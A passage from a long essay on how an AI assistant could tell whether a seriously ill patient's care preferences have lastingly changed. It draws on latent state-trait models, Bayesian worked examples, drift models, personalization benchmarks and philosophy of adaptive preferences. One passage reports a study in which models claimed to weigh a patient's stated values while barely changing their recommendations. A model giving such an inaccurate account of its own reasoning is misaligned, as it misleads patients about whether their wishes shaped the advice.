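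That is a sensible default for the general public, but it may be a poor one for people who have just become seriously ill. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer surveys that attitudes change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* largely reconciles the two sides, finding across 609 questions in seven surveys that changes within individuals were common but generally small. Three interviews also support firm conclusions only if researchers assume the right pattern of change. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* found that minor departures from the assumed pattern could badly bias one widely used three-interview model.

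Recording the situation each time also helps. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, warn that researchers who don't know what situations people were in may confuse the effects of time with those of the situation. If Marta was comfortable in March and in pain in September, both the date and the pain differ. Asking her in pain and out of pain in each month would separate their effects.

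Tinhof and Mayer explain other researchers' models in which a person can have a different stable level in each kind of situation. Marta might always prefer home when she is in pain and the clinic when she isn't, without any change of values. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that fixed profiles of simulated people leave out this kind of individual response to circumstances. An assistant could capture it by noting "prefers home when in pain" rather than just "prefers home."

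All of this assumes that the question means the same thing each time, and response shift can make that assumption false. If Marta recalibrates, her ratings may change permanently even though ξ has not. Vogelsmeier, Vermunt and colleagues (2020) offer a partial remedy in *Latent Markov Latent Trait Analysis for Exploring Measurement Model Changes*. Their method groups the occasions on which people answered by how the answers relate to what is being measured, so that researchers can avoid comparing ratings that mean different things. It requires many answers from many people.

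### Marta's reversal, worked by Bayes' rule

An assistant with only a few answers from one patient can still estimate how likely each explanation is. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability of each explanation before the answer by the probability of the answer if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The numbers below are illustrative.

Before Marta speaks in September, the assistant gives a probability of 0.2 to a lasting change, 0.3 to a passing state that has altered her choice, and 0.5 to no change. She would ask for home with probability 0.9 in either of the first two cases, and with probability 0.1, by mistake, if nothing had changed. When she asks for home, the assistant multiplies each starting probability by the probability of that request, which gives 0.18, 0.27 and 0.05. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.50, gives new probabilities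 of 0.36, 0.54 and 0.10.

The assistant could now ask her again while she is in the same pain, or wait until the pain is under control. Waiting changes one of the likelihoods. If the pain was behind her choice, she is much less likely to ask for home once it is controlled, though the probability in this example is still 0.2 because she may dread the pain coming back.

| What the assistant knows | Lasting change | Passing state | No change |
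|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from September yet | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| She asked for home in pain | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| She asked for home again in the same pain | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| She asked for home again once the pain was under control | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Marta's second answer in pain makes a mistake very unlikely, but it doesn't help distinguish a lasting change from a passing state. Both make that answer equally likely, so the odds of a lasting change against a passing state remain 2 to 3. Even if she gave the same answer a hundred times in the same pain, the probability of a lasting change would never exceed 0.40. Giving that answer once without the pain changes the odds to 3 to 1. If she had asked for the clinic when she was without the pain, the probability of a lasting change would have dropped to about 0.06.

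The result still depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose the assistant began with Vaisey and Kiley's default of 0.05 for a lasting change and 0.45 for a passing state. After the same two requests for home, one in pain and one without it, the probability of a lasting change would be only 0.32. The calculation also treats the two answers as independent. If Marta remembers what she said and wants to be consistent, her second answer is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

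### Repeated judgements about kidney patients

Researchers can study unstable answers by asking people the same difficult questions every few days, when little in their lives is likely to have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they drank before their diagnosis. The main results come from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session.

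Response stability is how often a person gives their most common answer when shown the same pair repeatedly. Someone who chooses Patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. On average, between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, and more did so when the pair involved harder trade-offs. The one-in-ten error rate used earlier for patients' treatment choices is within this range, although these participants were judging strangers, not planning their own care.

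Model stability is how consistent the rule behind a person's choices stays over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. They then measured how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice for 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement declined slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation of −0.12).

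The two measures can come apart. Someone may answer the six repeated pairs consistently while her weights shift enough to alter other choices. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure and found different patterns of change:

- The 196 people with more stable responses tended to simplify. Over the sessions, they relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them.
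- Another 55 people had stable models but less stable responses. They weighed many features in much the same way each time, yet often gave different answers to the same pair.
- The remaining 153 were less stable on both measures. They also used many features, and the estimated weights kept changing.

The last pattern is hard to interpret. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so a person who answers erratically will appear to have new weights in each session even if her values are fixed. The measure of shift in the weights was also a running total of squared changes, which can only go up. This group probably includes people whose views really were developing and people who were barely paying attention.

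Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if an AI system ought to follow it, for example because the person has thought more about the problem. Changes due to tiredness or inattention are not legitimate. The people who simplified may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a system should learn from their later answers. Or they may have got tired and stopped reading the other features, in which case it should learn from the earlier ones. Both would produce the same sequence of choices, so no one could tell them apart from the choices alone.

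The instability also made people harder to predict. One type of model, trained separately on each participant's answers, made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable one. In three of four tests, the error rate for the least stable group also rose with time since training. Giving more weight to recent answers would be reasonable if these participants' values had changed, but harmful if they were getting tired.

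### Other evidence, and how it can mislead

Since choices are not enough, an assistant would have to look for other signs that a change will last. If Marta still wants to be at home in December, for example, a single bad night is unlikely to explain it. But some passing states last for months. Asking repeatedly can also affect the answers. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that taking part in one round changed how people answered some questions in later rounds. A patient who has told her family three times that she wants to be at home may find it awkward to say anything else.

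A change of priorities should also affect related choices. In the toy model, Marta's weight for mobility drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Suppose someone offers her a home exercise programme that would improve her mobility by two points but take up time with her grandchildren, lowering her family score by one. She should accept if she still has her old weights, because she gains 0.8, but refuse with her new ones, because she loses 0.4. If she refused the clinic only because she couldn't face the journey, she should still accept the exercises, which involve no travel. This comparison would be much less useful if she were depressed, because a low mood can produce a whole set of consistent refusals, as it seems to have done in the older patients Hooper and colleagues studied.

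Marta's reasons may also help. "I can't face the ambulance" sounds temporary, while "my grandchildren come to me now" sounds more lasting. But people do not always know why they choose what they choose. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most stable responses had the largest gap between the weights they reported and the weights estimated from their choices, probably because they reported considering more features than they used. The difference between groups was barely significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

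*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that detects new preferences by looking for phrases such as "changed my mind about". It sensibly treats "I like X when tired" as a condition rather than a change. But software that relies on such phrases can miss people who change without announcing it, and someone in severe pain may sincerely say that she has changed her mind even if the change is temporary.

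Correcting false beliefs can show whether a change depends on them. If Marta refuses the clinic because she thinks patients there can't have visitors, the assistant can tell her that they can and ask again. If she now accepts, her priorities probably haven't changed. If she still refuses, her priorities may have changed lastingly, or she may be in a passing state such as pain, which the correction wouldn't relieve. She may also refuse because she doesn't believe the correction, or accept only to end the conversation. Severe depression makes this test especially unreliable, because it can lead patients to overestimate the risks of treatment however carefully someone explains them.

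Finally, the assistant could ask Marta whether she stands by her new choice and expects to feel the same in a month. Her view deserves a lot of weight, but she gives it in the same state in which she made the choice. A person in pain or despair may be quite sure that she finally sees things clearly. The assistant can at least check her forecast later. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes data that could show how accurate such forecasts usually are. Participants rated the same 52 preferences in seven surveys, predicted their future ratings, and described how they judged whether a change would last.

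These cues are correlated, so an assistant that counted them separately would become too confident. After Marta's first request for home, the odds of a lasting change against a passing state are 2 to 3, or 0.67. Suppose her reasons, her related choices and her own endorsement are each a third more likely if the change is lasting than if it is passing. Independent cues would together raise the odds to about 1.6. But if all three only reflect how she felt during one painful conversation, they count as a single cue and raise the odds only to 0.89.

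### Sudden change and gradual drift

An assistant that collects answers over months also needs a model of how preferences change. Change-point models treat a preference as constant until it jumps to a new level. The software finds the jumps that best fit the data, with a penalty for each one so that it doesn't treat every small fluctuation as a jump.

Suppose Marta's monthly ratings of the importance of mobility are 60, 60, 60, 20, 20, 20. The best single level is 40, and the squared errors around it add up to 2,400. One jump removes all the error, so the software will detect it if the penalty for each jump is below 2,400. If she instead has one bad month, her ratings might be 60, 60, 20, 60, 60, 60. The squared errors around the average then add up to about 1,333, and two jumps remove them. With a penalty below about 667, the software will wrongly report two changes of preference. *X-BCD*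 (2026), which uses home sensors to detect changes in people's routines, found the same trade-off. Low penalties picked up passing fluctuations, while very high ones missed nearly everything.

A penalty between 667 and 2,400 would handle both of Marta's examples correctly. But if her pain lasted for the final three months of the first series, the numbers would be the same as for a lasting change, so no penalty could distinguish the two.

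Gradual-drift models let the preference move a little at every step. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* sets out a version from research on learning, in which the true value x follows

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + drift

and each observation is xₜ plus noise. The variance of the drift is called volatility, and the variance of the noise is called stochasticity. The learner moves its estimate part of the way towards each new answer. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning*, emphasize that the size of this step depends on both quantities, so a learner has to estimate them together. A learner that mistakes noise for volatility will overreact to every odd answer.

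The best step settles at 27% of the distance to the new answer if volatility is a tenth of stochasticity, and at 62% if they are equal. The table shows the estimates if Marta's rating drops from 60 to 20 and stays there.

| Marta's answer | Estimate with 27% steps | Estimate with 62% steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 49 | 35 |
| 20 | 41 | 26 |
| 20 | 36 | 22 |

Both learners lag behind her, as a learner did in *PREFER* (2026) when simulated users gradually changed what they wanted from summaries of reviews. But both also change their recommendations too quickly. In the toy model, home scores higher than the clinic once the weight of mobility falls below 50%, so even the slow learner would switch its recommendation after a single answer, which may have come from a bad night. If Marta then said 60 again, both estimates would rise to just above 50 and the recommendation would switch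 back.

Limiting the size of each update is one way to prevent this. *PaperFlow* (2026), a system that recommends research papers, caps how far a user's profile can move in one round and accepts a new interest only after sustained evidence in a consistent direction. With a cap of five points, Marta's estimate would go from 60 to 55, 50 and 45, so the recommendation would change only after three answers. However, a real change would take just as long to register. Requiring a consistent direction may also work badly for people who go back and forth. *MEMOIR* (2026) offers this as a possible explanation for its weaker results among shoppers whose tastes changed moderately, but does not test it.

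Other systems learn from only some interactions. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) updates a language model only on the interactions that are most surprising given what the model has already learned about the user. This improved personalized text by 8% compared with updating on everything. But surprise doesn't prove that a preference has changed, since Marta's first night of severe pain would also be very surprising. The method also selects a fixed percentage of interactions in each period, so it would detect "drift" even in a user who hadn't changed.

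Neither model is right for every patient. A diagnosis may change someone's priorities within a day, while years on dialysis may change them slowly. Many people may change quickly and then settle. *PEARL* (2026) simulated this pattern with 75% of users changing their preferences over three rounds and then keeping the new ones. Every system's results fell sharply during those rounds. By the tenth round, a system that had kept trying different options during the rapid change was 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose what looked best at the time. With a seriously ill patient, the equivalent would be asking more questions while their priorities are changing, not trying out treatments.

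Both kinds of model also lack a term for a passing state that lasts through several interviews. They include only a true preference and momentary noise, so they must eventually treat the effects of months of pain as a change of preference. *Analyzing Stability and Change in Dyadic Attachment* uses a version of state-trait theory that allows states to carry over from one interview to the next. Adding such a term to an assistant's model would help only if the assistant saw the patient both in and out of that state.

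### Hard cases

The assistant may never get that chance if the depression lasts for months. If Marta is depressed in every conversation, the calculation is the same as for repeated answers in the same pain, and six months of steady refusals are little better evidence than two. Statistical models can also wrongly count a long illness as part of the person. In *Latent state-trait structure of BPRS subscales*, a study of people at high risk of psychosis or in a first episode, stable differences between people explained 57% of the variance in emotional symptoms over a year, but "stable" means only that the differences persisted during the study. A model of Marta's choices would likewise include a year-long depression in ξ. Treating the depression and asking again would be more informative, but treatment takes time and does not always work.

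Steady decline causes a different problem, because Marta may have no usual state to return to. Her breathing is worse each month, so the assistant cannot wait for conditions like those in March. *Distinguishing state variability from trait change in longitudinal data* (Geiser, Keller and colleagues, 2015) shows that classical state-trait models, which assume people vary around a fixed level, can hide a lasting change and misjudge how much of the variation is temporary. Growth models let the level itself change, but a steady trend in Marta's answers could come from changing values or from a steadily worsening state. Comparing her answers from better and worse hours in the same week would help a little. If she wants to be at home in both, her worst symptoms are probably not the only reason.

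Some patients don't have months, or even weeks, so the assistant may have to rely on changes within a day, for example by asking before and after a dose of pain relief. Chochinov's patients sometimes reported large changes in their will to live within 12 hours, so a short delay can be enough to find someone in a different state. But pain relief may also make a patient drowsy, and fear of dying doesn't pass in an afternoon. If there is no time for a second conversation, the probabilities in the example stay at 0.36 and 0.54. Whether to act on them is a separate decision, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

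A passing crisis can also cause a lasting change, although the example treats the two as alternatives. Suppose Marta wakes one night unable to breathe and thinks she is dying. For a week she is too frightened to leave the house. The fear fades, but she still wants to stay at home, because that night she realized how much she wanted her family near. An assistant that attributed her refusal to panic would have been right about the first week but wrong afterwards.

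There is no reliable way to predict which crises will lead to lasting change. *How people interpret life milestones is tied to how their personalities develop* (Setionago, 2026) reports on research in which the link between major events and lasting personality change depended on people's age and gender, how they saw the event, and who rated their personality. The assistant could add "a crisis that leads to a lasting change" as a fourth explanation, but on the first night Marta would give the same answer under it as under panic alone. Only later answers could distinguish the two, and even those might not, because a lingering fear of suffocating away from home could keep her answer the same for months, just as a new view of what matters to her would.

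## How well do current AI systems notice that a preference has changed?

Suppose Marta's assistant has her March request for the clinic on file. In August she mentions that her daughter has moved in next door, without saying that this changes anything. A friend would probably wonder whether she still wants to go away for weeks, but an assistant that relied on its file would not.

*HorizonBench* tests whether language models pick up on remarks like this. It contains 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations with an assistant. A user expresses a preference early on, then a life event changes it, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. In one example, a restaurant owner likes encouragement in the form of stories. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a boost before a radio debate,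 the model must choose between five replies, including one that tells her a story and one that gives her three steps for the next day.

The test has 4,245 questions, 59% of which concern a preference that has changed. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because the test includes only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history, so the reply that looks best at first sight is usually wrong.

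If a model's errors on changed preferences were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of those errors would match the user's old preference. All 25 models were above 25%, with an average of 29.2%.

The excess is small and comes mostly from the conversations written by OpenAI's o3, one of three language models used to write the benchmark's conversations. In o3's set, 38.2% of errors matched the superseded preference. The figures for the other two sets were 25.7% and 24.6%, about what we would expect if errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. In other versions of the test, the share rose to 54.3% when the developers also included questions that only three or four of the five models had got wrong, and to 47.7% when the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks. Models do seem to favor superseded preferences, but how strongly depends a great deal on how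 the questions are made.

The models also did badly on preferences that had never changed, with an average accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 25.1% for changed ones. A failure to notice change therefore can't explain most of their errors.

To check whether the questions have right answers, the developers showed people the earlier preference and the user's side of the conversation about the life event, and asked which of five preferences the user would have now. The majority of three annotators chose the intended one for 52 of 60 questions, so the events usually do point to the new preference. But a language model invented each event together with the preferences it was supposed to change. A new preference may be harder to infer from a real diagnosis, which isn't written to hint at one.

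### Stating the change

The 25 models are no longer the newest. The developers also tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on 200 of the questions about changed preferences.

| What the model was given | GPT-6 Astra, correct | Gemini 4 Argon, correct |
|---|---|---|
| The full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
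| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Among the newest models, Gemini 4 Argon did far better than GPT-6 Astra. Neither improved when given only the relevant conversations, which suggests that finding the evidence was not the main difficulty. Adding one sentence in which the user states her current preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

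The 11-point gain may overstate the value of the information. When the developers instead added a sentence about clearing out an email inbox, Gemini 4 Argon still gained 4.6 points, while GPT-6 Astra gained nothing. GPT-6 Astra also got half of the questions wrong even when the user had stated the change outright. Some of the replies may be unclear. When given a single reply and the list of five preferences, each model identified the preference that the reply was written to express only about 82% of the time.

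Many assistants search the history for passages that resemble the user's question and read only those. This lowered the scores of all five models the developers tried it on. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, depending on the search method. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, fewer than the 22.1% that picking passages at random would have found.

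The reason is that when Marta asks about her treatment, a search will find her request for the clinic but miss the remark about her daughter, since only the request is about treatment. Taking notes did not solve the problem either, even though the developers told the models to record any preference that had changed and why. A plain statement from the user helps these systems more than a better search of what she said before.

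### How often do life events change what people want?

To make the simulation realistic, the developers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. At each of seven surveys, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. The developers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this criterion.

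This is a serious objection to the benchmark's obvious lesson. The benchmark penalizes models for keeping a superseded preference, but after most of these events, keeping the old preferences would have been right. At this rate, an assistant that inferred new values from a diagnosis alone would be wrong more than four times out of five. It would also have to guess which values had changed. Even after the events that met the criterion, fewer than half of the six ratings had moved that far, and participants had chosen those six because they thought the event might affect those ratings.

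The 17.5% depends heavily on the cut-off. It would be 45.7% with a cut-off of two points and 6.6% with a cut-off of four. It may also include a lot of answer noise. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points for any reason, about 18% of events would meet the criterion even if they changed nothing. Ratings around events that participants cancelled could show how much people's answers move anyway, but the estimate leaves those events out.

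However, these were planned events, not serious illnesses. Nearly all participants were under 40, most worked in data annotation or AI training, and two weeks is a short time for values to change. A grave diagnosis probably changes priorities more often than a planned experience does. But even if it did so in 57% of patients, the share among Beeken's stem cell transplant recipients, an assistant that knew only the diagnosis could not tell which patients' priorities had changed. The diagnosis is a good reason for the assistant to ask Marta what she wants now instead of answering for her.

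### Memories that no longer apply

A change of circumstances can make a stored note about a user misleading even when the user's values stay the same. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys cycling to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but an assistant that then recommends a bike route has missed an obvious implication of the injury.

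The researchers wrote 400 scenarios of this kind and used each to test models in three ways. They asked directly whether the old information still held, made a request that assumed it did (such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day), and made an open request, such as a commuting plan for the week. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of the tests, while GPT-5.4 passed 15.7%.

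| Test of Gemini 3.1 Pro | The new remark concerns the same fact | The new remark concerns something else that affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes the old information | 30% | 14% |
| Open request | 71% | 55% |

The middle row is the most worrying for patients. A model that can identify outdated information when asked will usually still go along with a request that assumes the information is current. If Marta's son asked what she should pack for the clinic, an assistant might well write him a list, even though she had since made it clear she would rather stay at home.

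Some of the expected answers are bold inferences. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the expected answer is that the user has moved away. Asking the user seems more sensible. The three tests also don't check whether the assistant will suggest cycling again once the broken leg has healed. The user still loves cycling, so the assistant should keep its note of that.

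Of five existing memory tools, all running on GPT-4o-mini, only LightMem did better than the model alone (17.8% against 8.7%). LightMem usually found the new information when it was needed. But when it stored new information and came across a contradictory old entry, it marked the old entry for updating in only 3.3% of cases, so both usually stayed in memory.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype that decides which older entries are still current whenever it stores something new. It scored 68.0% with the same GPT-4o-mini model. Most of the gain came from direct questions and from rejecting outdated assumptions. On open requests, which most resemble ordinary use, it passed only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own.

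Leaving an outdated entry next to the current one can by itself cause errors. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four statements at a time, always including the latest version of the relevant fact. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. When an outdated version replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and 87.8% for Qwen3 (14 billion), although the instructions said that later statements replaced earlier ones.

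The updates in this experiment were often false in the real world (one credited *The Marriage of Figaro* to Thomas Kyd), so the models may have been falling back on what they had learned in training. A model could not have learned in training whether Marta prefers the clinic, so the effect might be weaker for a patient's preferences. Deleting every outdated entry could also remove valid records of the past, as *PACMI* (2026) points out.

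### Interests with an end date

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and treat a short-lived wish as a lasting one. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built 200 simulated users from more than a million real social media interactions, such as likes, saves and skipped posts, and traced 1,554 interests over about a month. People kept coming back to 77% of these interests, while 13% faded, 8% grew and 1% were short bursts.

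Some interests belong to a single occasion, such as planning a cruise or having a car shipped. Jiang and colleagues asked the systems questions after such an occasion had passed, and a language model judged whether the answers still relied on the expired interest. With GPT-5.5, the judge found this in 25.7% of answers when the model worked from a written summary of the user that it had kept up to date, and in 51.4% when it used Mem0, a tool that stores short facts and retrieves the ones closest to the question. For agents that searched the user's files themselves, the figure was 37% to 40%.

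Retrieval again did badly, and for a similar reason. A note about the cruise is still the best match for a question about holidays a month after the cruise has ended. Summaries did better here, perhaps because the model has to select what is still worth keeping each time it rewrites the summary. Yet note-taking lowered accuracy in *HorizonBench*, where the model had to infer an unstated preference. Summaries may help when an interest lapses, but hurt when the clue to a preference is a passing remark that seemed too unimportant to write down.

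These results concern hobbies and errands, and a month of data can't show that an interest will last. But illness brings short-term wishes too. Marta may want to talk only about oxygen equipment the week it arrives, and would be tired of the subject by the next month if her assistant kept bringing it up.

### How much of what people write depends on the moment?

If people's expressed values varied greatly from one situation to the next, an assistant would have good reason to distrust any single conversation. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. The study collected 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, three each from different forums. GPT-4o then filled in personality, values, motivation and risk questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. Differences between posts by the same person accounted for 74% of the variance in the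 scores, and stable differences between people for 26%. Drawing on latent state-trait theory, Harry and colleagues conclude that people's temporary states outweigh their stable traits.

The 74% includes measurement error as well as state, and there is reason to think the error is large. The study scored each post's features in two ways, once by matching words against dictionaries and once with a language model. Across posts, the two sets of scores for the same trait had an average correlation of just 0.06. If the two methods barely agree on which posts sound anxious, most of the variation in at least one set of anxiety scores has little to do with anxiety.

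Harry and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the methods are calibrated, but a correlation doesn't change if one method gives everyone higher scores or spreads them out more. They also point out that the two methods agree well (0.71) on the overall shape of a post's profile across all 26 scales. That agreement could just reflect what most people have in common, since nearly everyone will score higher on kindness than on gambling.

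Even the 26% may be mostly noise. Each person has three posts, and the average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score. If the variance of those averages were counted as variance between people, random scores would produce a between-person share of ⅓ ÷ (⅓ + 1), or 25%. The standard method corrects for this, but Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error inflates their between-person figure, which suggests that their method did not.

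The scores contain some real information. Posts in a forum about suicide scored as more neurotic and less confident, as one would expect. But the study can't show what share of a person's expressed values comes from their state at the time, and an assistant should not conclude from it that three-quarters of what Marta says comes from her mood.

The same paper reports that three language models gave much the same answers whichever of six psychological profiles they received. But the models were instructed to answer *as* the person described, so the test measured role-play more than how they would respond to a user in that state.

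In an experiment more relevant to training, Harry and colleagues had three reward models, which are learned functions for scoring replies, score identical replies with and without a description of the user. When the description was of a distressed, vulnerable user, one model raised its score by 0.76 standard deviations and another lowered its score by 1.12. The second model lowered its scores by about as much for all the other profiles, so it was probably reacting to being given any description, not to the distress. These models would be a poor guide for teaching an assistant how to treat someone who is having a bad day.

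### Acknowledging a preference without acting on it

All of these tests require the assistant to infer something, and it would presumably do better if the patient simply said what she values. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model read a case with either no stated preference or one of twelve, such as caring more about quality of life than its length. The model recommended treatment and rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

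All four models reported taking the patient's values into account every time she stated any. Their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.13 to 0.27 of the possible range, which is about 0.5 to 1.1 points on the five-point scale. (The paper also describes this shift as "3% to 7%" of the maximum, which doesn't match its own figures. Half a point out of a possible four is 13%.)

| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated preference | Average shift, as a share of the possible range | Shifts in the expected direction |
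|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations were 1.5 points more aggressive than those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3 Pro. This gap was larger than the average shift any model made in response to what the patient said she wanted, so in these cases the choice of model affected the recommendation more than her stated preference did.

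It is hard to say how far the recommendations *should* have moved. Someone with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever her values, and some preferences, such as wanting to make her own decisions, don't clearly call for more or less treatment. The shifts were larger for the preferences that do call for one or the other, averaging 0.31 of the range for attitudes to risk and 0.28 for trading off quality and length of life. The comparison also rests on two cases, one in oncology and one in cardiology, with one answer per model for each preference, and it relies on the models' ratings of their own advice. Basu treats the results as exploratory.

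Still, given the gap between what the models reported and what they recommended, an assistant that tells Marta it has considered her wish to be near her family may be giving her almost the same advice as before. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning about treatment did not help, and the average shift fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Having it score each treatment option against those values raised the shift to 0.23, but this was a single case and the difference was not statistically significant. A more reliable check would be to run the same case with the opposite preference and see whether the advice changes.

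## Which of a patient's successive preferences should count?

Suppose nobody doubts that Marta has changed. Every month since September, on good days and bad ones, she has asked to stay at home, and she always gives the reason that her family now matters more to her than walking. Her son believes her but still wants her to go to the rehabilitation clinic. He says she stopped caring about walking only because she couldn't do it any more.

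He may be right about the cause. Better measurement can't settle whether that is a reason to discount what she wants.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. According to a review of Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" for wants that shrink to fit what is available. On Elster's account, people don't notice the change, and it spares them the frustration of wanting what they can't have.

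Elster contrasted this with learning. Someone who has tasted the grapes and found them sour will still think so if the vine drops within reach, but the fox will probably change its mind. Similarly, if a drug let Marta walk again and she returned to her old priorities, that would give her son's view some support.

It would not be conclusive, though. People with a colostomy valued life with one much more highly than former colostomy patients did. One could say that the current patants had merely talked themselves out of wanting what they couldn't have. But perhaps patients wanted what made sense while they had a colostomy, and stopped wanting it when their situation changed.

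Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum add a second condition. They call a preference adaptive if limited options caused it and the person has come to prefer something worse. Sen's example, quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, is a person who is "ill-fed, undernourished, unsheltered and ill" but happy, having learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". He concluded that happiness and satisfied desires are poor measures of how well a life is going, and that we should instead look at what a person is able to do and be. Nussbaum drew up a list of such abilities, including good health and moving about freely. By that list, Marta has lost something important, however content she is.

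This argument is better at showing what Marta is owed than what she should choose. A health service that closed its clinics because patients had given up asking for them would be exploiting their resignation. But a patient who turns down a place at a clinic has not necessarily misjudged her own interests.

### The reply from disability scholars

People often discount what disabled people say about their own lives because they think disabled people have merely got used to their circumstances. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes Elizabeth Barnes's answer to the claim that disability is obviously a misfortune. Barnes says most people today think it common sense that being disabled is less good than not being disabled, but most people probably thought the same about being gay in the 1950s, and Europeans probably thought it about being female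 in the 1200s.

Barnes also argues that the adaptive-preference argument is circular when used to show that disability is bad. To call disabled people's contentment adaptive in Sen and Nussbaum's sense, we must already have a reason to think that disability is worse than the alternative. *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (Barnes 2009) defends Barnes's own view that disability is in no way a suboptimal feature, although having a disability can be a harm in a restricted sense.

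Marta's son would therefore need some independent reason to think that she would be better off at the clinic. He might have one, since breathlessness is unpleasant in a way that using a wheelchair need not be, and her disease will probably shorten her life. One can accept everything Barnes says about disability and still think this illness is bad for Marta. That is a reason to treat the illness, but it doesn't show that a stay at the clinic, which would improve her mobility but reduce her time with her family, is the better choice.

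Taking patients' testimony seriously also means listening when they say they want their health back. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that people who have made peace with hardship may still prefer something better, even if they no longer actively desire or pursue it. The contented colostomy patients who would still have traded part of their lives for normal bowel function had such a preference, and Marta may too.

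Khader tries to identify which adapted preferences are suspect without treating the people who hold them as dupes. She thinks people with few options often choose reasonably among them. Roughly, she considers a preference suspect if it is bad for the person's basic flourishing, bad conditions produced it, and the person would probably give it up after thinking it over in better conditions.

Marta might want to stay at home because her grandchildren visit every afternoon. Or she might want to stay because her place at the clinic has been cancelled twice and she has come to feel that a woman of her age shouldn't take up a bed. Only the second reason makes her preference look suspect, and the remedy is to offer her a bed and talk to her about it, not to send her there against her will. But Khader's approach still needs some account of flourishing, and Barnes's objection will apply again if that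 account assumes that a good life involves walking.

### What the healthy can't know

A different argument favours Marta's present preferences. When she was healthy, she didn't know what being ill would be like, and now she does.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes what she cares about. Paul (2019) illustrates this in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* with an offer to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted with their new lives, but they tell you that you have to become a vampire to understand. You can't compare the two lives by imagining them, because you can't accurately imagine life as a vampire and don't know what you would want once you were one.

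In *Illness as transformative experience*, Carel, Kidd and Pettigrew (2016) argue that serious illness fits this description. Even doctors who become patients often say that nothing in their work prepared them for it. Carel and colleagues also cite patients' high ratings of their own well-being as evidence that illness changes people, but mood can recover without any change of values. They accept that some people don't change at all.

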